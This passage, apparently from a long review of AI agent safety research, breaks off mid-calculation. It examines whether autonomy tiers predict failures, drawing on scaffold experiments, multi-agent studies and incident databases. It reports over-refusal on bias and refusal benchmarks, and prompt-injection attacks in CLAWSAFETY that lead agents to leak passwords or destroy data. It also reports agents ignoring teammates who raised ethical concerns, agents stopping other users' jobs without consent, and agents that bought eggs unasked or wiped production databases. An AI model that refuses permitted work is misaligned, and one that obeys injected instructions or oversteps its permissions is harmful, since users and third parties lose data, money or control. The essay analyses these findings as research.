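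This is weaker evidence in favour of agents than it seems. The ReAct scaffold called the model again only after the model used a tool, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with records of this kind (24%) included a tool call. The rest were effectively single calls with longer instructions. A model also has little reason to use a calculator to answer questions about social bias. So the near-zero result may not hold for agents that search the web or work through a long task.

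### Small averages hid larger changes

Some changes also cancelled out in the averages for ReAct and multi-agent, so the next table compares each architecture with direct calls on the same questions.

| Question set | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

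Adding a critic made the models more truthful but worse on the bias questions. Only four of these twelve changes are practically zero under the 2-point margin. The multi-agent average of −0.8 would be a poor guide for someone choosing an architecture for a recruitment tool, where bias matters most.

Part of the loss on BBQ may reflect excessive caution rather than prejudice, since refusing to draw a conclusion that the passage supports also counts as a failure. Some of the test's passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown", while others do contain the answer. With a critic, the models did slightly better on the first kind (from 96.8% to 98.6%) and much worse on the second (from 84.9% to 67.9%).

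A follow-up experiment supports this reading. Gringras tested all six models on 300 BBQ questions using three chains, each of which made four calls and differed from the others only in its instructions. The mildest chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The strictest, which told the models to look hard for bias, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). On passages that contained the answer, "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

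On 300 TruthfulQA questions, a strict check for misconceptions raised accuracy for all six models, by up to 18.7 points for Llama 4. Llama got more than half of that gain with the mildest chain, so the extra calls may have helped by themselves. Any scheme based on architecture would put all these chains in the same tier, yet their results differ far more than the averages for direct calls, ReAct and multi-agent setups do.

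### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four sets consist of multiple-choice questions. Under map-reduce, the model usually drops the answer options when it splits a question into parts. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but the options reached the workers in at most 5 runs at any position. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, often confidently, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice among options the workers had never seen.

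To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
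| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options explain nearly all of the loss for Opus 4.6 but none of it for Llama 4. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the improvement. Longer reasoning probably didn't cause the original drop. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered their scores by between 5.5 and 30.0 points.

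Most of the map-reduce effect therefore seems to come from one detail of how the scaffold passes on information. A different version of the same architecture can avoid most of it. In a small comparison using DeepSeek and 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular agent framework, lost only 4. In the LangChain version, the workers could see the original question.

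A drop of this kind means that the models became less safe in one sense, since anyone who ran these tests on a map-reduce system would see the failures. But it doesn't show that the models' values or judgement changed. Rewriting a multiple-choice question as an open one, with no new architecture, changed some scores by a similar amount or more. On 220 matched questions, the open version scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. The two versions needed different scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap.

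Scoring can also produce false differences between architectures, because agents tend to write longer and less tidy answers. In a side test, two agent frameworks differed by 48 points on factual questions, but the gap fell to 15 points after correcting a scoring program that had read the pronoun "I" as a choice of answer. An earlier version of the whole study detected refusals by keyword, a method that Gringras later found would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

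### One architecture, opposite effects

The same architecture affected the six models very differently. The table shows the change from direct calls in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
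| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers by 15.5 points to 69.7%, which was still slightly higher than Llama 4's rate when called directly. A buyer who chose the simpler architecture without considering the model could easily end up with the lower score.

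The sycophancy questions produced the sharpest contrast. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models with usable data was only 0.4 points, so it is a poor guide to how either model changed.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the questions that the models wrote for their workers. When these repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus 4.6 repeated such details for about half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter, which fits the pattern. But DeepSeek repeated them most often, for 58% of the questions, and lost only 4.2 points. The analysis was also unplanned and correlational, so the cause remains uncertain.

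Changes in safety that go in opposite directions for different models weaken the claim that risk rises with the tier more than small changes do. If an architecture made every model slightly less safe, its tier could still serve as a mild warning. When the direction depends on the model, a risk officer can't tell from the tier whether to expect more failures or fewer.

### How much each factor explains

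Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the answers goes with each factor:

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Question set | 15.1% |
| Combination of model and question set | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Combination of architecture and question set | 1.5% |
| Architecture | 0.5% |
| Combination of model and architecture | 0.5% |

Compared with the architecture, the choice of questions explains about 33 times as much of the variation, and the model explains about three times as much. Most of the remaining variation is between individual answers.

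These shares are easy to misread. A factor can explain very little variance and still matter in practice, as a rough calculation shows. The average scores of the four architectures (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.00086. Each single answer is either safe or unsafe, and if a share *p* of about 0.74 are safe, the variance of single answers is

*p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.194.

Dividing 0.00086 by 0.194 gives about 0.4%, close to the 0.5% that Gringras obtained with a fuller method. So a drop of 7 points, which few companies would ignore, accounts for less than 1% of the variance. The effect was much larger for some combinations of model and benchmark. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points depending on the architecture.

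The question sets' large share partly reflects how much they differ in difficulty. In direct calls, the models gave the safe answer to 90.8% of the BBQ questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The shares also depend on what Gringras included. Three of the four architectures gave almost the same average, and including more designs like map-reduce would have increased architecture's share.

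Gringras cites SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks for robots and other agents with bodies, on which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. The relative size of the two effects therefore depends on which models, architectures and tasks researchers compare.

### Answers are not actions

All four question sets measure only what a model writes. The model can't delete a database or empty a bank account in any of them, so they can't test the failures that worry Su and colleagues or Bilal and colleagues. Gringras calls bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal "proxy" properties for this reason. The multi-agent design also consisted of only one model and a critic, whereas other studies set out to compare larger teams with single agents.

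Another weakness is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Small choices about prompts and formats may have favored that model. Without Opus 4.6, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains clear, and the small effects of ReAct and multi-agent are no longer statistically significant.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, tested whether hidden instructions could make agents take harmful actions. They built 120 cases in isolated computers that imitated the workspaces of professionals such as software engineers, lawyers and hospital administrators. In each case, an attacker hid instructions in an ordinary file, email or web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as sending out private data. They tested five models in the OpenClaw scaffold, then tested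 one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Nanobot, a lightweight alternative, and in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with added limits on file and network access.

| Model | Scaffold | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 60.8% |
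| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 75.0% |

Changing the scaffold moved the rate by up to 8.6 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 35 points. The kinds of harm also differed between models. In OpenClaw, no attack got Sonnet 4.6 to forward passwords or destroy anything, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

The difference between models is much too large to be chance, but the difference between scaffolds could be. If each rate came from 120 independent cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scaffolds would be about 12 points. Using the same cases in each scaffold probably makes the comparison more precise, but Wei and colleagues don't give enough detail to say by how much.

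The counting is also unclear. The paper describes 40 cases for each route of attack, with each case decided by the majority result of three runs. Some of the rates for Nanobot and NemoClaw, such as 33.3%, can't come from 40 cases counted this way. NemoClaw's higher rate seems more likely to be due to chance or a difference in counting, since it would be odd if its extra restrictions had made the agent easier to attack.

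Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and scaffold, and some of their detailed rates support this. When Sonnet 4.6 ran in OpenClaw, attacks through email succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% in Nanobot. For a company that mainly wants an agent to handle email, that 17.5-point gap matters more than the overall one. But only one model ran in all three scaffolds, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.1 would also do worse in Nanobot or would do better, as Llama 4 did under map-reduce.

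The three scaffolds are also very similar. Each lets a single model work in a loop with files, commands and web pages, so most schemes would put all three in the same tier. The experiment shows how much the success rate of attacks can vary within a tier, but it can't show whether attacks succeed more often in higher tiers.

### What a label without the model misses

Under a scheme that ignores the model, like Milosevic and Rabhi's, an OpenClaw agent keeps its tier when its owner replaces Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.1. Its permissions and diagram also stay the same. But attacks would succeed 75% of the time instead of 40% if the rates Wei and colleagues measured carried over to the owner's work.

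The same rates can be used for a small test of how much knowing the model improves a forecast of attack success in a new scaffold. To predict the rate for Sonnet 4.6, someone who knows only the type of agent might use the average of the five models in OpenClaw, 59.7%, which is 13.9 points too high for NemoClaw and 11.1 points too high for Nanobot. Someone who knows the model can use its own rate in OpenClaw, 40.0%, which is 5.8 points too low for NemoClaw and 8.6 points too low for Nanobot. Knowing the model reduces the error in both cases, though only a little for Nanobot, and two forecasts about one model are a very small sample.

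A model's score on a similar test is more helpful than its general reputation for safety. In Gringras's comparison of question formats, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best when the questions were multiple-choice, and Opus 4.6 did best when they were open-ended. Gringras also estimated how reliably an overall score would rank the models if the questions and architectures changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation included only five models, so the interval is too wide to show whether the overall score is useless or very good.

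A risk officer who has to set rules before any testing could reasonably record the exact model version beside the tier and treat the agent as a new system whenever the model changes. Gringras goes further and recommends testing each combination of model, instructions and scaffold before relying on it. That is expensive for a company with hundreds of agents, but it can save money by starting with the agents whose permissions could do the most damage, which it can identify without tiers.

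## Whether teams of agents behave differently from single agents

Milosevic and Rabhi's top tier is for groups of participants that work under shared rules, and Google's ladder also ranks a team above a single agent. A separate tier for teams would help forecast safety if teams failed more often than single agents on the same work. It would also be useful if teams failed in ways a single agent can't, because companies would then need different tests and controls for them. Researchers have found examples of both, but neither is true of every team.

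### Teams that accept more harm

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams. Ten of the jobs were consulting proposals based on conduct that US agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. In the transcripts, managers split up the work without passing on ethical limits, and some agents ignored those who raised concerns and stopped emailing them.

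Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, set out to explain such gaps using five Claude models. In one task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below about $1,000. The test has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the program treats *t* patients, the budget requires

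4,000*t* + 500(100 − *t*) ≤ 100,000,

so *t* can be at most 14. A program that stays within budget therefore misses at least half of the cases, and the agents have to choose between money and lives. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

In a second task, agents build a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. Half the articles are misinformation, which tends to attract more views. Here the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

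The basic team had nine agents, all running on the same model. A project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that built the whole program, and with nine-agent teams that had extra safeguards. They ran most combinations about 30 times. The table shows how many points higher or lower each alternative scored on safety than the basic team.

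| Model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: team with safety lead | Sepsis: team with lead and safety document | News: single agent | News: team with safety lead | News: team with lead and safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +3.1 | +4.9 | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +16.6 | +7.0 | +15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +12.0 | +7.0 | +4.1 |
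| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +14.6 | −5.6 | +10.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +13.8 | −0.2 | +11.7 |

Single agents scored higher than the basic team in all ten comparisons, but the size of a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. The scores also measure what an agent chooses to do more than how skilled it is, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case.

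### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists call the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else "diffusion of responsibility." John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968 with bystanders to emergencies. To look for it among agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, discovered that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Sonnet had to support each "yes" with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, the basic team did all three less often than the single agent.

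The researchers then checked how much of the sepsis gap these behaviours could account for. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than basic teams. Among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program, the gap was 18.4 points. It fell to 16.8 after also adjusting for discovery of the harm, and to 3.9 after adjusting for attempts to fix it. The three behaviours therefore account for

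(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because nobody assigned them at random. Whatever made some agents test more might also have made them treat more patients. Sonnet 4.6 also knew each run's final result when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgement despite instructions to ignore it.

On the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, and that share isn't statistically significant. Agents in basic teams rarely noticed the misinformation problem. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis results but leaves most of the news gap unexplained.

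A coder is usually right to stick to one module, since agents that rewrite their colleagues' files uninvited can also cause damage. The most successful remedies assigned responsibility for the whole system. The manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, who had to check the finished program and could change any file. The manager could also write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The specification did little to increase testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules.

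Teams with both the lead and the document did better than the basic team for every model in both tasks. On sepsis, the Mythos Preview team with both scored 24.7 points higher than the single agent. Some of that advantage comes from the added emphasis on safety, because single agents also tended to score higher when their instructions made them responsible for safety.

Other remedies were unreliable. A group chat raised the Mythos Preview team's sepsis score by 54.2 points but lowered the Opus 4.6 team's by 2.8. Review by fellow coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

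### When each user has a separate agent

Those agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from the same limited resource. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everybody, with teams in which each user has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in three of the four settings.

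| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Programmers share testing machines before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

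Most of these scores measure lost value, such as unfinished research jobs, and provide little evidence about unsafe actions. The clinic comes closest to a safety test, because an urgent patient may miss a deadline for treatment. Besides being a single agent, the coordinator has the advantage of receiving every user's request directly.

Teams failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. In the personal assistant setting, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often finished the order before the message reached its context.

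The remedies that helped were also specific to each task. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47% of failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request on a second attempt, about the same as the 46% for reruns with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised that to 73%. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions lifted Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, higher than with a coordinator but without those instructions. Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message each other also did better there than teams whose agents could (81% against 70%), although they could still share information through patients' notes.

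### How errors spread

A simple formula in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why a central checker might help. Suppose *n* agents each do one subtask and make a mistake with probability *p*, independently of one another. If a checker catches a share *d* of the mistakes, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With eight agents and a 5% error rate on each subtask, the team fails 34% of the time without a checker and about 10% of the time with one that catches three-quarters of mistakes. But a single agent that did all eight subtasks with the same error rate and no checker would also fail 34% of the time. In this model, the extra risk comes from the number of subtasks, not from dividing them among agents.

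Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the effect of coordination in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The tasks test skills such as financial analysis and programming. Agents in "independent" teams never communicate, and the system simply joins their answers. In centralised teams, agents report to one coordinating agent, in decentralised teams they debate among themselves, and in hybrid teams they do both.

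| Design | Error amplification in transcripts | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination problems create, based on the text that agents produce along the way. It does not mean that agents failed seventeen times as often. In the last column, which is calculated from the average success rates, independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other designs failed about as often as one. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than those averages imply.

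A central agent can also make things worse. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread quickly through teams with a central agent and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The two results are compatible if a central agent contains errors when it checks what it receives and spreads them when it only passes them on. In the sepsis task, the basic team did badly even though its project manager was a central agent.

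### Failures that need more than one agent

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, which fall into three groups: poor system design (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and inadequate checking of the result (23.5%). Only misalignment between agents requires a team by definition, since a single agent can also receive vague instructions or skip the final check. The sample contains no single agents for comparison, so it can't show whether teams fail more often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a description of a system's architecture isn't enough to tell which of the 14 types of failure the system is likely to have.

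Kim and colleagues did include single agents, and they counted coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, separately. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrids. Centralised teams lost relevant information less often than single agents (8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2%). A team can therefore have a kind of failure that single agents don't and still fail no more often overall.

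Some group failures don't lower the group's score. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank jobs belonging to other users' agents, without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so judging runs only by total output would have rewarded it.

A group can also fail even when its members behave reasonably on average. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could finish all eight jobs only if at least six chose resource A and at least two chose B. Giving the agents in each group different numbers in their prompts barely changed the total choosing A (158 of 216, compared with 160), but it changed the mix within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.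 Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect because the outcome depends on how their choices combine.

### Number or organisation

In Gringras's experiment, adding a critic lowered average safety by only 0.8 points. This is compatible with the large gaps in the sepsis task because the answering agent still saw the whole question and remained responsible for the answer. The exchange also allowed at most one revision, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that interaction failures often need time to develop and generally don't appear in question-and-answer tests. Safety fell more in Gringras's map-reduce setup, where workers saw only part of the question, much as the coders in the sepsis task saw only their own modules.

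The number of agents alone predicts little. Kim and colleagues found that team size had no significant effect on performance after accounting for the model, the task and how the agents coordinated, although their main comparison covered only one to four agents. On the sepsis task, a team of nine Mythos Preview agents could score far below or well above a single agent, depending on whether one of the nine was in charge of safety.

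Group size may matter more in large groups or when some agents are hostile. In the simulated financial markets of *WolfSociety* (2026), a smaller share of harmful agents was enough to make larger groups collapse under the same interaction rules, although the number of harmful agents needed was still higher.

A team's organisation is the better predictor, but knowing whether the team is flat, hierarchical or built around a hub isn't enough. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that the ethics gap didn't depend strongly on which of these structures a team had. They also found no consistent gap for the GPT models they tested, so results from Claude teams may not carry over to other models. In the sepsis task, the outcome depended on whether an agent had to check the finished product and could change any part of it.

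Whether the model or the agent design matters more for safety depends on the task. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis runs, the choice of model explains 5% of the variation in safety scores, and the choice between a single agent and the different team designs explains another 16%. On the news task, the model explains 24% and the design adds 6%. A tier for "teams" would group all the nine-agent designs together, although two of them differed by 84 points on the same task with the same model. Naming a safety lead didn't help Opus 4.1 on either task, so a risk officer would learn more by asking who checks the finished work and has the authority to fix it, and then testing the team on the job it will do.

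## Checking tiers against records of real failures

Public collections of AI incidents record what went wrong when people used AI systems for their own purposes, rather than on tasks researchers chose, such as the sepsis task. These records could show whether systems with more autonomy fail more often or in different ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question using 695 of these incidents.

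### Finding the incidents

The records came from two repositories as they stood on 17 June 2026. AIAAIC, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, had 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. Both summarise publicly reported cases and link to the news coverage.

Wang and colleagues collected incidents that involved any of 98 agent products they had listed, incidents tagged "agentic", and incidents with "agent" or "bot" in the title. This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the linked reports, they excluded 135 records that did not involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between an agent and the people who used or encountered it, such as disputes over training data.

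The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 228 incidents, and the 695 in the study are roughly three-quarters of the relevant cases in the two repositories.

Wang and colleagues also use "agent" broadly. They include ChatGPT, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, some of which other schemes would not count as agents. They wanted low-autonomy systems as a baseline.

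### Why only two bands

They rated each incident by the role people actually had when the failure occurred. Autonomy is low if the user directs the work or takes part in it, and is involved in each of the agent's contributions. It is high if the agent takes the lead and the user only delegates, approves or observes. In one high-autonomy case, a Tesla driver died after Autopilot had been engaged for 37 minutes of the trip. He was still required to supervise it, but had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A rating based on his intended role would not have reflected how little he supervised it.

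Two of the researchers independently rated 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (kappa 0.95), more than on any of the failure types they also coded (0.74 to 0.93). Both raters had helped write the definitions, and they read the same reports, so outside raters might agree somewhat less.

Wang and colleagues used two bands because incident reports rarely describe an agent's approval rules, or whether it ran in the background, consistently enough to support finer ratings. As a result, an agent whose user approves a plan in advance shares a band with one whose user only sees a summary afterwards, although Feng and colleagues' levels would separate them. Wang and colleagues therefore can't test whether three or five tiers predict failures better than two.

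The AI Incident Database has some autonomy ratings, from a labelling scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The scheme has three levels, and level 1 is the most autonomous. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 incidents with labels from this scheme.

### The same failures in different forms

Of the 695 incidents, 453 (65.2%) were low autonomy and 242 (34.8%) were high. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 failure modes, all of which occurred in both bands. One incident can involve several modes.

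| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | High share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 | 28% |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 | 18% |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | 50% |
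| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 | 44% |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 35% |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | 25% |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Failed intervention | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 | 40% |
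| No effective repair | Those affected can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 48% |
| Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role over repeated use | 43 | 13 | 23% |
| Overextended authority | Access granted for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 64% |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy mostly changes the form a failure takes, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. In their example of a boundary violation at low autonomy, a student asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the picture. In the high-autonomy example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

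Two cases in which repair failed show a similar contrast. Microsoft Copilot wrongly accused a German journalist of crimes he had only reported on, and the claims returned three days after a correction, though Microsoft could in principle correct them. Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

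The difference in reach is less clear. In one high-autonomy incident, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user. But low-autonomy failures can affect outsiders too. When the news app NewsBreak's AI made up a Christmas Day murder, local police had to publicly deny the story. Low-autonomy failures can also cause severe harm. Two of these cases ended in suicide after the users became dependent on companion chatbots.

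Tools and permissions explain much of the contrast between the paired cases. An image editor can't buy eggs at any level of autonomy, because it has no access to a payment card. Wang and colleagues note that Operator would have returned a list if it had been configured only to report. In another case, a Cursor coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. It used an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but could also destroy production data. Anyone who checked the token's permissions beforehand could have seen the danger, whereas a "high autonomy" label would have applied equally to an agent with a harmless token.

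The finding that all 12 modes occur in both bands is also weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues built the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents and merged categories that seemed to describe the same breakdown. If categories are broad enough, some will almost certainly occur in both bands. They accept that the result is a property of their taxonomy and that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different modes.

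### Why the counts are not failure rates

High-autonomy cases make up 34.8% of all incidents, but 44% of incidents of insufficient control (36 of 81) and 18% of incidents of unclear provenance (40 of 224). Concluding that autonomy makes agents harder to control or better at showing their sources would also require data on how much people used each kind of system.

Suppose that high-autonomy systems account for a share *q* of all use, and that *h* high-autonomy and *l* low-autonomy failures appear in the records. If every failure were equally likely to reach the repositories, the failure rate at high autonomy, relative to the rate at low autonomy, would be

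(*h* / *l*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

The next table applies this formula to three invented values of *q*. A result above 1 means high-autonomy systems fail more often for the same amount of use.

| Incidents | *q* = 10% | *q* = 35% | *q* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 695 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Insufficient control | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unclear provenance | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The same 695 incidents could therefore mean that autonomous systems fail nearly five times as often as the others, or less than half as often.

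Comparing two failure modes removes *q*, because *q* affects both in the same way. The ratio of high-autonomy to low-autonomy cases is 36/45 for insufficient control and 40/184 for unclear provenance, so it is 3.7 times as large for insufficient control, whatever the amount of use. This would be evidence about the mix of failures at high autonomy, but not about how often they happen. The comparison also depends on publicity. A journalist is more likely to write about an agent that ignores an order to stop than about one that fails to cite a source, and this difference may be larger or smaller for chatbots.

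Some of the pattern may also come from the definitions. The mode most skewed towards high autonomy is "no timely intervention", with 54 of its 60 cases rated high. Raters called autonomy high when the user was not involved in each step, and this mode requires that the user had no real chance to step in, so the two ratings overlap. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the differences between the counts.

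The records have other problems that knowing *q* would not solve. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate catalogue of agent failures, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so companies with good disclosure programmes look worse, and that it seldom records controls that worked. It also counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had. In Wang and colleagues' study, the incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so the comparison is partly between old systems and new ones.

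The ratings also came after the failures. A rater who reads that an agent wiped a database already knows that nobody stopped it, which could make the agent seem more autonomous than it would have seemed before the failure. To test whether tiers predict failures, someone would have to assign them in advance.

### What a proper test would record

Car safety researchers face the same problem with crashes, which mean little without the number of miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that serious crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. For agents, a test of whether tiers predict failures would need at least the following:

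- **Use.** The number of tasks or hours in each tier, including all the uneventful ones.
- **Configuration.** The model, tools, permissions and approval rules at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that existing databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, since they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.
- **Severity.** How much harm the failure did, who suffered it and whether anyone could reverse it.
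- **The tier.** A rating made before the outcome was known.

The amount of use required is large but not absurd. Suppose that serious failures occur once in 10,000 tasks in one tier and twice in 10,000 in the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

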